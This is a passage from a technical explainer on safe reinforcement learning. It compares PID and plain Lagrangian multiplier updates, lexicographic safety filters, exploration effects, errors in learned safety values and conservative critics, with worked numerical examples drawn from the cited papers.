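PID control did much better in two tasks, slightly worse in one, and failed in the goal task. The measure leaves out everything that happens before the cost first reaches the limit, including the size of the initial overshoot, so a method can score well even if it takes a very long time to bring the cost down to the limit.

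In the enlarged version of March 2026, Spoor and colleagues used ten seeds and eight tasks, adding four in which simulated robots have to limit their speed. Again, neither update rule was consistently best. PID control did especially badly in the goal task with a limit of 10, where its final cost averaged 27.47, nearly three times the limit, compared with 9.06 for the plain update. This comparison covers only the last 5% of training, so it does not show how many violations either method had in total.

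The gains probably explain it. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, while Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their 2020 experiments. Stooke and colleagues' settings also list a cost scaling of 1/10, but even if that reduced the controller's input tenfold, a gain of 1 would still have a thousand times the effect of Spoor and colleagues' gain. FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, has default gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1.

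With a proportional gain of 0.0001, an excess of 17.47 adds less than 0.002 to the multiplier, which is negligible compared with the best fixed multiplier for this task, 4.67. In practice, the experiment tested integral control with a very small step size.

The multiplier rose slowly. It started at 1 and had to rise by about 3.67 to reach the lower bound, which requires an accumulated excess cost of 36,700 at an integral gain of 0.0001. Training lasted about 30 million time steps with one update every 20,000 steps, or roughly 1,500 updates. To accumulate that excess by the end of training, the cost would have had to average 34.5, which is 24.5 above the limit. The final cost of 27.47 is what one would expect if the multiplier was still rising.

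### How fast was the plain update?

Spoor and colleagues list a step size of 0.035 for the plain update, 350 times the PID controller's integral gain. That ratio may exaggerate the difference, because they ran their experiments with OmniSafe, a software library. Its code passes the excess to an optimiser, a routine that sets the size of each step, rather than adding 0.035 times the excess directly. OmniSafe's documentation page, *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the plain rule but lists the optimiser as a separate setting.

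The settings table in the 2025 version does not name the optimiser, but it was probably Adam, a common choice. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a similar library, specifies Adam with the same learning rate of 0.035. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so a steady excess of 1 and a steady excess of 40 both raise the multiplier by about 0.035 per update.

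OmniSafe's PID code, by contrast, adds the raw excess multiplied by K_I. In the illustrative figures that follow, the cost stays 40 above the limit while the multiplier rises from 1 to 4.67.

| Update | Rise in λ per update | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule, step size 0.035 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Adam, step size 0.035 | about 0.035 | about 105 |
| PID integral term, K_I = 0.0001 | 0.004 | about 920 |

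The excess shrinks as the multiplier rises, which slows the PID version further. At an excess of 17.47, it would need about 2,100 updates, more than the whole run contained. At an excess of 40, the plain update was about 9 times as fast as the PID version with Adam and about 350 times as fast with the plain rule.

The lower bound on violations, λ*/α, also no longer applies under Adam, because it assumes that each step is proportional to the measured excess. Under Adam, total violations depend mainly on how many updates the multiplier takes to climb and how unsafe the policy is during them. At an average excess of 20, a climb of 105 updates would accumulate about 2,100 in violations, compared with the 36,700 that the PID settings require. Both figures are rough calculations from the published settings, not measured totals.

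The results on the goal task therefore don't show that a well-tuned PID controller is less safe than a plain multiplier. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains and conclude that the method needs careful tuning, which their results support. Without trial runs, a designer has no reliable way to pick the gains, and trial runs on the real robot would themselves cause violations.

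Smoothing can also weaken the proportional term. At each update, OmniSafe's code keeps 95% of the old smoothed excess and adds 5% of the new excess. After a sudden, lasting rise in cost, the proportional term takes about 14 updates to reach half its full strength. With the same smoothing, the peak in the worked example would stay at about 2.75 instead of falling to 2.25. The delay matters less in the 2020 button task, where training ran for about 3,000 updates.

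### Other ways to avoid the early violations

Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with the multiplier fixed at the best value they had found for each task. These agents gained reward more gradually and behaved more cautiously during training, while agents with an automatically updated multiplier first pursued reward and only then came back towards the limit. However, finding the fixed values took a long search. In the button and push tasks, the plain automatic update also ended with a higher reward than the fixed multiplier.

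They question whether violations during training should be the main concern. They argue that because Lagrangian methods only approach the limit over time, a designer could let training run and deploy the best policy it produced. This doesn't help much when a robot learns in a real room, because the damage happens before anyone can select a policy.

Newer update rules are designed to reduce the early violations while relying less on the choice of gains. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), in which the controller estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The large reductions they report are best cases and don't carry over to a PID controller tuned for a different task.

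## How does lexicographic filtering choose actions during learning?

A Lagrange multiplier changes the policy only after the cost of past episodes has been measured, whereas lexicographic filtering checks safety values before every action. The number of violations under filtering depends on how the filter sets its standard for acceptable actions and on what happens when the agent explores at random.

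### One time step of the algorithm

The agent learns two value functions, Q_S for safety and Q_R for reward. The safety signal is the negative of the cost, so without discounting, a safety value of −0.6 means 0.6 expected collisions from here to the end of the episode. In each state s, the algorithm does the following:

1. Look up the safety value of every action.
2. Keep only the permitted actions, P(s), whose safety values pass the filter.
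3. Take the action in P(s) with the highest reward value.
4. Observe the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′, and move the two values of the chosen action a little way towards these targets:

safety target = −c + γ max Q_S(s′, a′), over all actions a′

reward target = r + γ max Q_R(s′, a′), over a′ in P(s′)

Looking up every action requires a finite list of actions, so a robot with a continuous steering angle would have to divide the angle into a few settings. Both targets come from Q-learning, a standard method that values an action by its immediate result plus the best value available afterwards. The reward target differs from the standard one by taking the maximum over only the permitted actions. Skalse and colleagues restrict the maximum this way, as do Li and Czarnecki (2018) in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

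Without the restriction, the reward values would include rewards from actions that the filter blocks. Suppose "forward" leads to a narrow gap beside the table. Squeezing through the gap is worth 10 but fails the safety filter, and the best permitted action there is worth 2. "Left" leads to an open lane where the best permitted action is worth 6. With an unrestricted maximum, "forward" is valued at 10, so the robot drives to the gap, where the filter blocks the way through and the robot can get only 2. With the restricted maximum, "forward" is valued at 2, so the robot turns left.

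The safety target has no such restriction, because safety is the top objective. It therefore estimates how safe the robot would be if it acted as safely as possible from the next step on, but the robot actually takes the most rewarding permitted action. If the filter allows some slack, the difference in safety can build up over an episode.

### Three filters on the same four actions

The original thresholded method comes from Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. It treats all actions whose safety values reach a fixed threshold τ as equally safe:

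P(s) = { a : Q_S(s, a) ≥ τ }

Li and Czarnecki measure each action against the safest one available instead, and permit any action that falls short of it by no more than a slack δ:

P(s) = { a : Q_S(s, a) ≥ max Q_S(s, a′) − δ }

Skalse and colleagues use the same formula but call δ a tolerance and keep it very small. They use it to treat actions that are almost equally safe as tied, while Li and Czarnecki use it to give up a little safety for progress on other objectives.

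The table gives an example in which the robot is close to the physical table in the room and has four actions to choose from. The threshold is −0.3, the slack is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.01.

| Action | Safety value | Reward value | Threshold | Slack | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.60 | 9 | removed | removed | removed |
| Left | −0.25 | 7 | **chosen** | removed | removed |
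| Right | −0.10 | 4 | permitted | **chosen** | removed |
| Stop | −0.05 | 1 | permitted | permitted | **chosen** |

All three filters remove "forward", but each chooses a different action. With the tolerance, the robot stands still to avoid 0.05 expected collisions.

The threshold limits the absolute risk of each action, while the slack limits only how much riskier an action can be than the safest one available. In a more crowded part of the room, every safety value might be 0.5 lower. No action would then reach the threshold, but the slack filter would still choose "right", because the differences between the actions would be the same. In an open part of the room, stopping might be perfectly safe, with a safety value of 0, while driving forward has a value of −0.2. The threshold would permit driving forward, but the slack filter would not, because stopping is safer by more than the slack.

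A threshold filter needs a rule for states where no action passes. Gábor and colleagues' method, as Li and Czarnecki describe it, handles these states by replacing each safety value Q_S with min(τ, Q_S), then choosing the action with the highest clipped value and using reward to break ties. In the table, the clipped values are −0.60, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, so the last three actions tie and reward decides between them. If all four values were below −0.3, clipping would change nothing and the method would choose the safest action regardless of reward. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as a version of theirs with zero tolerance, but the two give the same result only if the safety values are clipped first. A filter that uses a slack or a tolerance doesn't need a separate rule, because the safest action always passes.

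Clipping values during learning can make the algorithm remove an action that meets the safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is −0.3 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with a safety value of 0 or to one with −0.5. The action's true value is −0.25, which passes. But if the algorithm clips each sample to at most −0.3 before averaging, it averages −0.3 and −0.5, gets −0.4 and removes the action. Li and Czarnecki therefore learn unclipped values and apply the filter only when they compare actions. They also distrust any fixed threshold because the values neural networks learn are often inaccurate.

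A single threshold can also be wrong for most states even when the values are exact. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze where the top objective is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Discounting makes the exit worth less the further away it is, so if the threshold equals the full exit reward, only the final step into the exit meets the threshold. Everywhere else, no action passes, and the agent takes the shortest route, which crosses the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action passes because the agent could always reach the exit later, so it may never get there.

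The slack also needs a suitable scale. Skalse and colleagues mention that designers who don't know the scale of the values could set the slack as a percentage of the best one. For safety values, this has the odd effect that the slack is zero where a perfectly safe action exists and grows as the best available action becomes more dangerous.

### Filtering with networks trained separately

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply a threshold filter to chance constraints, which limit the probability of being in an undesired state. They use deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of every action in a state. One network learns the main objective, and each constraint has its own network. They train the networks separately and combine them only when the controller chooses an action.

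The controller checks the constraints in order of rank. If some actions meet all of them, it takes the best of these for the main objective. Otherwise, it narrows the actions to those that meet each constraint in turn, until it reaches a constraint that none of the remaining actions meet. It then takes the remaining action with the lowest expected cost for that constraint.

Each network learns with the best value over all actions, without restriction, so none of them depends on the thresholds. A designer can therefore change the permitted probability without retraining the networks. The drawback is the problem of the narrow gap, in which the network for the main objective estimates values as if the controller will later be free to ignore the constraints.

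In Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's experiment, a controller balances a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right with one of five forces. The controller should keep the pole within 0.03 radians of upright and, with lower priority, the cart within 0.1 metres of the centre. The main objective is to use little force. They trained each network for about 400 episodes, then tested each controller for 100 episodes of 200 steps.

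| Controller | Time outside position range | Time outside angle range | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle network alone | 48.1% | 0.7% | 0.39 N |
| Position network alone | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.97 N |
| Filter, 5% allowed | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.39 N |
| Weighted sum, aimed at 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.54 N |

With the limits raised to 15%, the filter reduced the average force to 1.17 N using the same networks. The cart spent 12.2% of the time outside one range and 8.5% outside the other. The weighted sum uses fixed weights found by a grid search, so it is not a Lagrangian method with an adjustable multiplier. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa acknowledge that finer tuning could improve the weighted sum.

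The rule for unmet constraints mattered more than the filter itself. The controller uses the position or angle network to choose an action only when no action appears to meet that network's constraint. With violations allowed 5% of the time, it chose 85% of its actions with the position network and 4% with the angle network. Yet the cart was out of position only 0.3% of the time, or less than one step per episode. The paper's formula converts the 5% limit into a threshold of 10 discounted steps, which the cart should have met easily. Either the position network greatly overestimated the time out of position, or the experiment used a tighter threshold than the formula gives. The low violation rates are therefore weaker evidence for filtering than they appear, since the controller mostly just minimised time out of position.

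All these figures describe behaviour after training. During training, the network for the main objective learns without constraints, and on its own it still left the cart out of position roughly three-quarters of the time. Training this network on a real cart would have violated the position constraint almost continuously. Training the networks separately is therefore best suited to a simulator, where violations do no harm.

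### Norms in place of collisions

The same way of choosing actions appears in work on agents that follow social and legal norms. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains agents with one value function for reward and another for norm violations, with each violation counting as −1. The thesis builds on a system by Neufeld that uses a threshold and, if no action reaches it, takes the action with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz finds the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary and gives his own agents either a strict ranking or a slack.

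One of his examples is a self-driving taxi with a customer waiting nearby, where stopping on the road and speeding are both forbidden.

| Action | Expected violations value | Reward value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | −1 | 100 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 |

With a strict ranking, the taxi keeps only the two legal speeds and picks 50 km/h. Any slack below 1 gives the same result, but with a slack of exactly 1, all four actions pass the filter and the taxi stops illegally. Alcaraz observed this kind of trade in a simulated grid world, where an agent with a slack of 1 took a shortcut over the pavement and earned more reward but committed one violation.

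He also advises against discounting violations when episodes have a fixed maximum length. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unavoidable violation 200 steps away has a value of only −0.13, so an action leading to it would pass a threshold of −0.3.

### Random exploration bypasses the filter

Most Q-learning agents explore by taking a random action in a small share of time steps, so that they keep testing their value estimates. In Skalse and colleagues' algorithm, and in the general version that Tercan and Prabhu describe, the agent decides whether to explore before it applies the filter. If it explores, it chooses randomly from all actions, including those the filter would have removed.

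Suppose the robot explores in 10% of time steps, one of its four actions is unsafe in every state, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Even with perfect safety values, the expected number of unsafe actions per episode is

200 × 0.10 × 1/4 = 5.

While exploring, the robot takes about 5 unsafe actions per crossing that its filter would have prevented, or about 5,000 over 1,000 episodes. If each one causes a collision, the robot averages 5 collisions per crossing from exploration alone. That is within a limit of 10, but with a limit of 3 it adds an average of about 2 per episode to the training violation total for as long as exploration continues.

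Reducing the random rate over time prevents many unsafe actions. If the rate is 1/k in episode k, the expected number of unsafe actions over 1,000 episodes falls to about 370, with about 150 of them in the first ten. But the rate cannot fall too quickly, because the convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Some experimenters never reduce it to zero. Alcaraz's agents took random actions at least 10% of the time throughout two million training steps, or about 200,000 times. He then tested their final behaviour in a separate run without exploration.

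In a Lagrangian method, collisions caused by random actions count towards the measured cost, so they can raise λ and make the policy more cautious elsewhere. A filter that uses the Q-learning target above doesn't adjust in this way, because the target is calculated as if the agent will take the safest possible action at every later step, with no chance of a random one.

Suppose a route runs right beside the table for 20 steps, and at each step one of the four actions would hit it. Q-learning gives this route a safety value of 0, the same as a route through the middle of the room, because a careful robot would never hit the table. But with 10% random actions, the expected number of collisions along the route is 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. Skalse and colleagues also allow the SARSA update, which uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, random or not. SARSA would learn a safety value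 of about −0.5 for the route beside the table, and a threshold of −0.3 would then rule it out, so the robot would still take random actions but in places where they do less harm.

### Exploring only among permitted actions

A more direct remedy is to apply the filter first and draw the random action from the actions that remain. In the four-action example, this would reduce unsafe actions per episode from five to zero, if the safety values are correct.

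Li and Czarnecki filter actions during part of their exploration. At each time step, their algorithm can select one objective to explore, and it then draws a random action from those that pass the filters of all higher-ranked objectives. When a car explores different speeds, for instance, it picks only among actions that it considers safe. But when it explores safety, the safety filter doesn't apply, because the car is trying to learn that filter. If the robot spent half of its random steps exploring safety, it would still take 2.5 unsafe actions per episode.

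One filter in their system works from the first time step. It is the top-ranked objective in their driving task, a hand-written rule that removes impossible lane changes, such as moving left where there is no left lane. Designers can mix rules with learned values because each objective only has to output a set of permitted actions. A similar rule for the robot, such as never driving forward with an obstacle within 10 centimetres, would prevent some collisions before the robot had learned anything.

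Li and Czarnecki tested the system in a traffic simulator, at an intersection with random traffic. After 30 hours of training, a standard deep Q-network with a weighted sum of the objectives collided in 32.9% of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 10.9% for the lexicographic version. Another version, which learned separately how to avoid each surrounding vehicle, collided in 3.6% and reached a good policy in about 500,000 training steps instead of 3 million. These results don't isolate the effect of filtered exploration, because the standard network also combined the objectives differently. The collision rates were also measured after training, not during it, though faster learning does shorten the period in which the agent drives badly.

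Filtered exploration can speed up learning about lower-ranked objectives. Li and Czarnecki point out that a car acting at random would rarely reach the intersection, so it might never learn the traffic rules that apply there. A car that avoids crashes while it explores gets there more often.

The drawback is that the agent stops gathering evidence about the actions it has removed. If the robot clips the table the first time it tries to drive past, "forward" may get a safety value that is far too low. A robot that explores among all actions will eventually try again and correct the value, but one that explores only among permitted actions may avoid a good route for the rest of training, unless what it learns in similar states raises the estimate. If a safety value is too high, the filter keeps permitting the action, and the robot discovers the error by colliding.

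## What happens when the learned safety values are wrong?

A lexicographic filter removes a dangerous action only if the action's safety value is low enough, and at the start of training the safety values contain no information about danger. The agent corrects some errors by learning from collisions, but others can last for the rest of training. Even errors that average to zero cause harm, because the filter lets through dangerous actions whose safety values are too high, and the agent then picks whichever of them gives the most reward.

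### Before the agent has any data

In the simplest case, the robot keeps its safety values in a table with one entry for each action in each state. If the designer sets every entry to 0, a threshold of −0.3 permits every action, so the robot takes the most rewarding one. With a learning rate of 0.1, each collision moves the action's value a tenth of the way towards −1. The value is −0.27 after three collisions and −0.34 after the fourth, when the filter removes the action. A filter with a slack of 0.1 would remove it after two collisions.

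If every entry starts at −1, no action passes the threshold. The robot then takes the action that looks safest, and since all the values are equal, reward again breaks the tie. The target for a collision is now −2 instead of −1, because the best value in the next state is −1 instead of 0. A single collision therefore lowers the action's value to −1.1, below the others, and the robot immediately stops choosing it. However, safe behaviour takes a long time to reach a passing value. The target for a safe step is the best value in the next state, which is also −1, so values can rise only from the last step of the episode backwards. Until they do, the robot largely ignores reward.

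A safety critic, the neural network that usually replaces the table, starts with random weights, so at first it gives slightly different values to different actions for no meaningful reason. If these values vary by about 0.05, a slack of 0.1 permits nearly every action, while a slack of 0.01 often leaves just one, determined by the random weights.

An agent that stores its safety values in a table needs four collisions separately for each state beside furniture, so 500 such states would take 2,000 collisions. A neural network needs fewer because it applies what it learns to similar states.

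Dangers that begin several steps before the collision take longer to learn. Suppose the robot turns towards the table so fast that all four of its possible next actions lead to a crash. The target for the turn is the best safety value available afterwards, which stays at 0 until the robot has tried all four actions and crashed each time. With the threshold and learning rate above, all four actions fail the filter after 16 collisions, but the turn fails only after 27.

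### Errors that last

Chance can also push an acceptable action below the threshold of −0.3. An action that causes a collision one time in five has a true value of −0.2, so it should be permitted. Two collisions in a row, which occur about once in 30 tries, would lower its estimate from −0.2 to −0.35. If the robot explores only among permitted actions, the estimate stays at −0.35 and the action remains blocked. If the robot instead chooses at random among all actions in 10% of time steps, it tries this one about once in 40 visits to the state, and it needs at least two safe tries to raise the estimate above −0.3 again.

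When exploration is restricted, underestimates of safety build up and the filter becomes more cautious than its designer intended. This usually lowers reward but not safety, unless the filter blocks the safest action. For example, a robot that always braked too late early in training may learn a low safety value for braking, so the filter blocks braking and leaves only less safe actions.

### How the filter selects for errors

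Consider a state with five unsafe actions, each with a true safety value of −2, and a threshold of −1. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An unsafe action passes if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that at least one of the five passes is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%.

If unsafe actions pay more than safe ones, the agent takes an unsafe action whenever one passes. It therefore acts unsafely in 58% of such states, although the critic is wrong by enough to matter for only 16% of the unsafe actions. The probability rises with the number of unsafe actions and falls quickly as the critic improves:

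| Unsafe actions in the state | At least one passes, standard deviation 1 | At least one passes, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

A slack filter has the same weakness. If we add one perfectly safe action, with a true value of 0 and the same kind of error, at least one of the five unsafe actions passes a filter with a slack of 1 55% of the time. Even with no slack, an unsafe action has the highest estimate 24% of the time.

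Raising the threshold to −0.5 reduces the 58% to 29%, but it also blocks more good actions. The perfectly safe action would pass 69% of the time instead of 84%.

A real network tends to make similar errors on similar actions. This lowers the chance that at least one unsafe action passes the filter, but when one does, others are likely to pass too. The errors also persist between updates, so the robot can repeat a mistake every time it returns to the same state.

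### Why safety values come out too high

The errors in this example average zero, but Q-learning also overestimates safety values on average. Its target uses the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be one with a positive error. If a state has four actions with true values of −0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate averages −0.29. An action that leads to this state would then seem to meet a threshold of −0.3. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this overestimation may do more damage with several objectives than with one. Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation by choosing the next action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. Li and Czarnecki used a version of this for their driving agent.

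Critics are also unreliable in unfamiliar states. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent that pursues goals but switches to a pretrained safety policy when its critics predict danger. With one safety policy, the agent made no mistakes in three training runs, but with the worst it made more than 25. In the pole-balancing task, the agent had recognised the danger and switched before every mistake, but too late to prevent it. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that they had seen few similar states and actions. The paper proposes continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

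Rare accidents are hard to learn about because training may include few or none of them. If a manoeuvre causes a collision 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 tries produce no collision, which leaves the critic with no evidence of the risk. Designers can give the critic more examples by penalising near misses too. In Li and Czarnecki's simulator, the car received a safety penalty when it collided and whenever it was within three seconds of a collision and getting closer.

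### Noise around a threshold

When an agent has only one objective, a small error in its learned values usually does little harm, because the agent can only confuse actions of similar value. When one of its objectives has a threshold, the same error can make an unacceptable action look acceptable, and the result may be very different. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a small simulated task called Space Traders in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*.

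A spacecraft delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. It can travel each leg indirectly (100% success rate), directly (90%) or by teleport (85%). The less reliable options are faster. The spacecraft must complete at least 88% of its missions and, subject to that, minimise travel time. The best plan is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time.

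Ding and colleagues tested four versions of a thresholded lexicographic agent. They trained each version 20 times with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and 20 times with a rate that fell steadily to zero, running 20,000 episodes each time. The table, compiled from their results, shows how many runs ended with a plan below the 88% threshold.

| Version | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
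|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With a penalty for failed missions | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With added statistics about whole episodes | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choosing among nine complete plans | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last version gives the clearest evidence. The agent picks a complete plan at the start of each episode and learns one pair of values per plan, so only errors in those values can mislead it. It found the best plan in 14 of 20 runs with the constant rate and in all 20 with the falling rate.

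The size of the noise explains these failures. A learning rate of 0.01 is roughly equivalent to averaging the last 200 outcomes. By that estimate, a plan with a true success rate of 85% appears to exceed 88% about 12% of the time, while the best plan appears to fall below 88% about 17% of the time. In one run, a plan that succeeds only 81% of the time had several lucky successes in a row, and the agent twice rated it the best. Ding's earlier thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), notes that 0.01 is already a small learning rate for such a simple task.

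A falling learning rate doesn't prevent violations early in training, however. In the run that Ding and colleagues illustrate, the agent choosing among complete plans settled only after about 10,000 episodes, halfway through its training. A falling rate also doesn't fix errors that have other causes. The standard agent with a falling rate ended on the same needlessly slow plan in all 20 runs. Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a bigger problem with neural networks, which add approximation errors.

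The learned safety values must be even more accurate when the tolerance is narrow. The convergence proof by Skalse and colleagues requires learning rates that shrink and a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. In the earlier four-action example, the safety values of "right" and "stop" differ by 0.05, so errors of that size can reverse their order.

### Bias from a fixed threshold

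Li and Czarnecki argue that a fixed threshold can turn random network errors into a systematic bias. Their argument concerns the original 1998 method, which clips safety values at the threshold τ while learning them. For a safe step, the target is

min(τ, γ max Q_S(s′, a′)).

With a threshold of −0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a safe next state should have a clipped value of −0.3. Multiplying by γ gives −0.297, which clipping returns to −0.3, so the target is correct. But if the network's estimate is slightly too low, at −0.304, the target becomes −0.301 and the action fails the threshold. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, clipping removes the error. Only the errors that make an action look more dangerous survive. To avoid this bias, the error must be smaller than

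(1 − 1/γ) τ,

which is about 0.003 here. The margin shrinks further as γ approaches 1, so an agent that looks far ahead needs a nearly perfect critic.

This bias makes a robot block safe actions, so it mainly reduces reward. Learning unclipped values, as Li and Czarnecki do, removes the bias even if the filter keeps a fixed threshold. The only remaining concern is their broader doubt about the accuracy of neural networks. They used a slack of 0.2 during training.

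Their driving results from 2018 are encouraging, but they don't test this argument. The lexicographic car collided less often than the network trained on a weighted sum. It also failed to yield in 0.9% of test episodes, compared with 8.5% for that network, and made turning errors in 7.6%, compared with 16.4%. However, both lexicographic versions used a slack, which Li and Czarnecki adjusted by hand after training, and they didn't train a version with a fixed threshold for comparison.

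The version with the fewest collisions learned a separate safety value for each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles and scored each action by the lowest of these values. An overestimate for one vehicle therefore did no harm if the value for another vehicle was lower. On a ring road not used in training, the car collided in 3.5% of episodes, about the same as at the original intersection.

### Conservative safety critics

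Since values that are too high lead to collisions and values that are too low mostly cost reward, a designer may prefer a critic that errs towards caution. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, such as a walking robot falling over. In the terms used here, its safety values are deliberately too low. If F is the estimated probability of failure, the critic minimises

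½ (prediction error)² + α (average F for actions in the data − average F for actions the policy would choose).

The added term raises the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy is likely to take but that are rare in the data, where those estimates are least reliable. The weight α controls the size of the increase.

To choose an action, the agent draws one from its policy and checks whether F is below a threshold. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest F. This is a filter, although the policy itself learns with a Lagrange multiplier. The threshold depends on the allowed failure rate χ and on recent experience:

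threshold = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the last round of training).

With γ at 0.99, an allowed failure rate of 3% and a recent rate of 2%, an action passes only if its estimated probability of failure is at most 0.01%. If the recent rate exceeds 3%, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the agent takes the least risky action it has sampled. The filter therefore responds to measured failures, unlike a fixed threshold, and this fallback may choose many of the actions early in training.

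Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ M/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and M is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. Greater overestimation lowers the bound, and larger policy changes raise it.

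The bound can be far too loose to be useful with the settings from the paper's experiments, where γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01. The only general limit the paper gives for M is 2, so the last term could be as large as 2,800. The critic's estimates never exceed 1, so Δ is at most 2 and can lower the bound by no more than 200. The bound could therefore still be in the thousands, which guarantees nothing because a probability is at most 1. The true M may be much smaller, but it can't be calculated before the update. A further theorem states that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the amount of experience if χ shrinks over time, but its proof also needs the overestimation to outweigh the last term.

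The experiments are stronger evidence. In five simulated tasks, a point and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in a separate task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures during training than with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. They show the failure counts only as curves, averaged over four runs. Two of the comparison methods also ended with almost no failures, but the conservative critic reached that level much earlier.

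Failures still occurred early in training, even with an allowed rate of zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the untrained critic, and they acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold at this stage. The failure rate fell below the allowed rate after about 500 episodes. They also note that an agent that learns about failure only by failing must fail at least a few times. In the car task, giving the agent 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe before training considerably reduced the number of failures.

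It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the conservative term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α and found nearly the same performance. One possible reason is that the term's two averages nearly cancel when the data come from a policy close to the current one. The closest comparison method used 20 ordinary critics instead of a conservative one and had more failures, but it was adapted from a different algorithm.

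### Pessimistic critics since 2025

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) extends this idea. It identifies underestimated costs, which correspond to safety values that are too high, as a key cause of violations during training. Its method stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost when the agent comes near them again. A correction keeps this extra cost from distorting the estimates too much. The paper reports significantly fewer violations at a similar reward. For the robot, one collision with the table would also raise the estimated cost of nearby states, which could prevent some of the repeated collisions needed when each state's value is learned separately.

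Other methods train several critics and use a pessimistic estimate of cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate, so that an action isn't allowed just because one critic underestimates its cost. The paper calls this a heuristic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) takes the average estimate and adds a multiple of the standard deviation between critics. It treats cost differently from reward because errors in reward values do no harm as long as the actions are still ranked correctly, but the agent compares cost values with a fixed budget, so their size matters too.

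In the example with five unsafe actions, suppose the robot has five critics with independent errors and uses the lowest of their safety values for each action. An unsafe action passes only if all five critics overestimate it by more than 1. The probability that at least one unsafe action passes falls from 58% to about 0.05%, but the perfectly safe action passes only 42% of the time instead of 84%. Critics that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

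*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains its critic to keep cost estimates above a set level for unsafe actions and for actions unlike those in the data. Both this method and *Don't Trade Off Safety* learn offline from a fixed set of recorded experience, so the agent can't cause new violations during training. Their results therefore don't show how many violations a pessimistic critic would prevent during exploration.

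The effect of pessimism also depends on the filter. Lowering every safety value by the same amount makes a threshold filter stricter but does not affect a slack filter, which uses only the differences between actions' values. A slack filter becomes safer only if the critic lowers the values of uncertain actions more than those of familiar ones. An exploring agent then avoids the actions it needs to learn about. If the critics give different values for the left side of the room, for example, the robot stays on the right and collects no data that could resolve the difference.

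## Can filtering exceed the limit when the safety values are accurate?

Yes, the robot can exceed the limit even when its safety values are exact. The cost limit covers the whole episode, but the filter evaluates each action only by the cost that may still follow it, so it leaves out collisions that have already happened. The robot may also drive less safely later than the driving its safety values are based on.

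### Spending the same budget twice

Suppose the limit is 5 collisions per crossing and the designer sets the threshold at −5 to match. Each half of the room has a slow, collision-free detour and a fast shortcut. The first shortcut causes 4 collisions and saves 30 seconds, and the second causes 5 and saves 10.

At the start, the first shortcut has a safety value of −4, because the robot could still finish by the clean detour. The filter permits the shortcut. At the halfway point, the second shortcut has a safety value of −5, so the filter permits that too. The robot takes both and has 9 collisions, although every safety value was correct.

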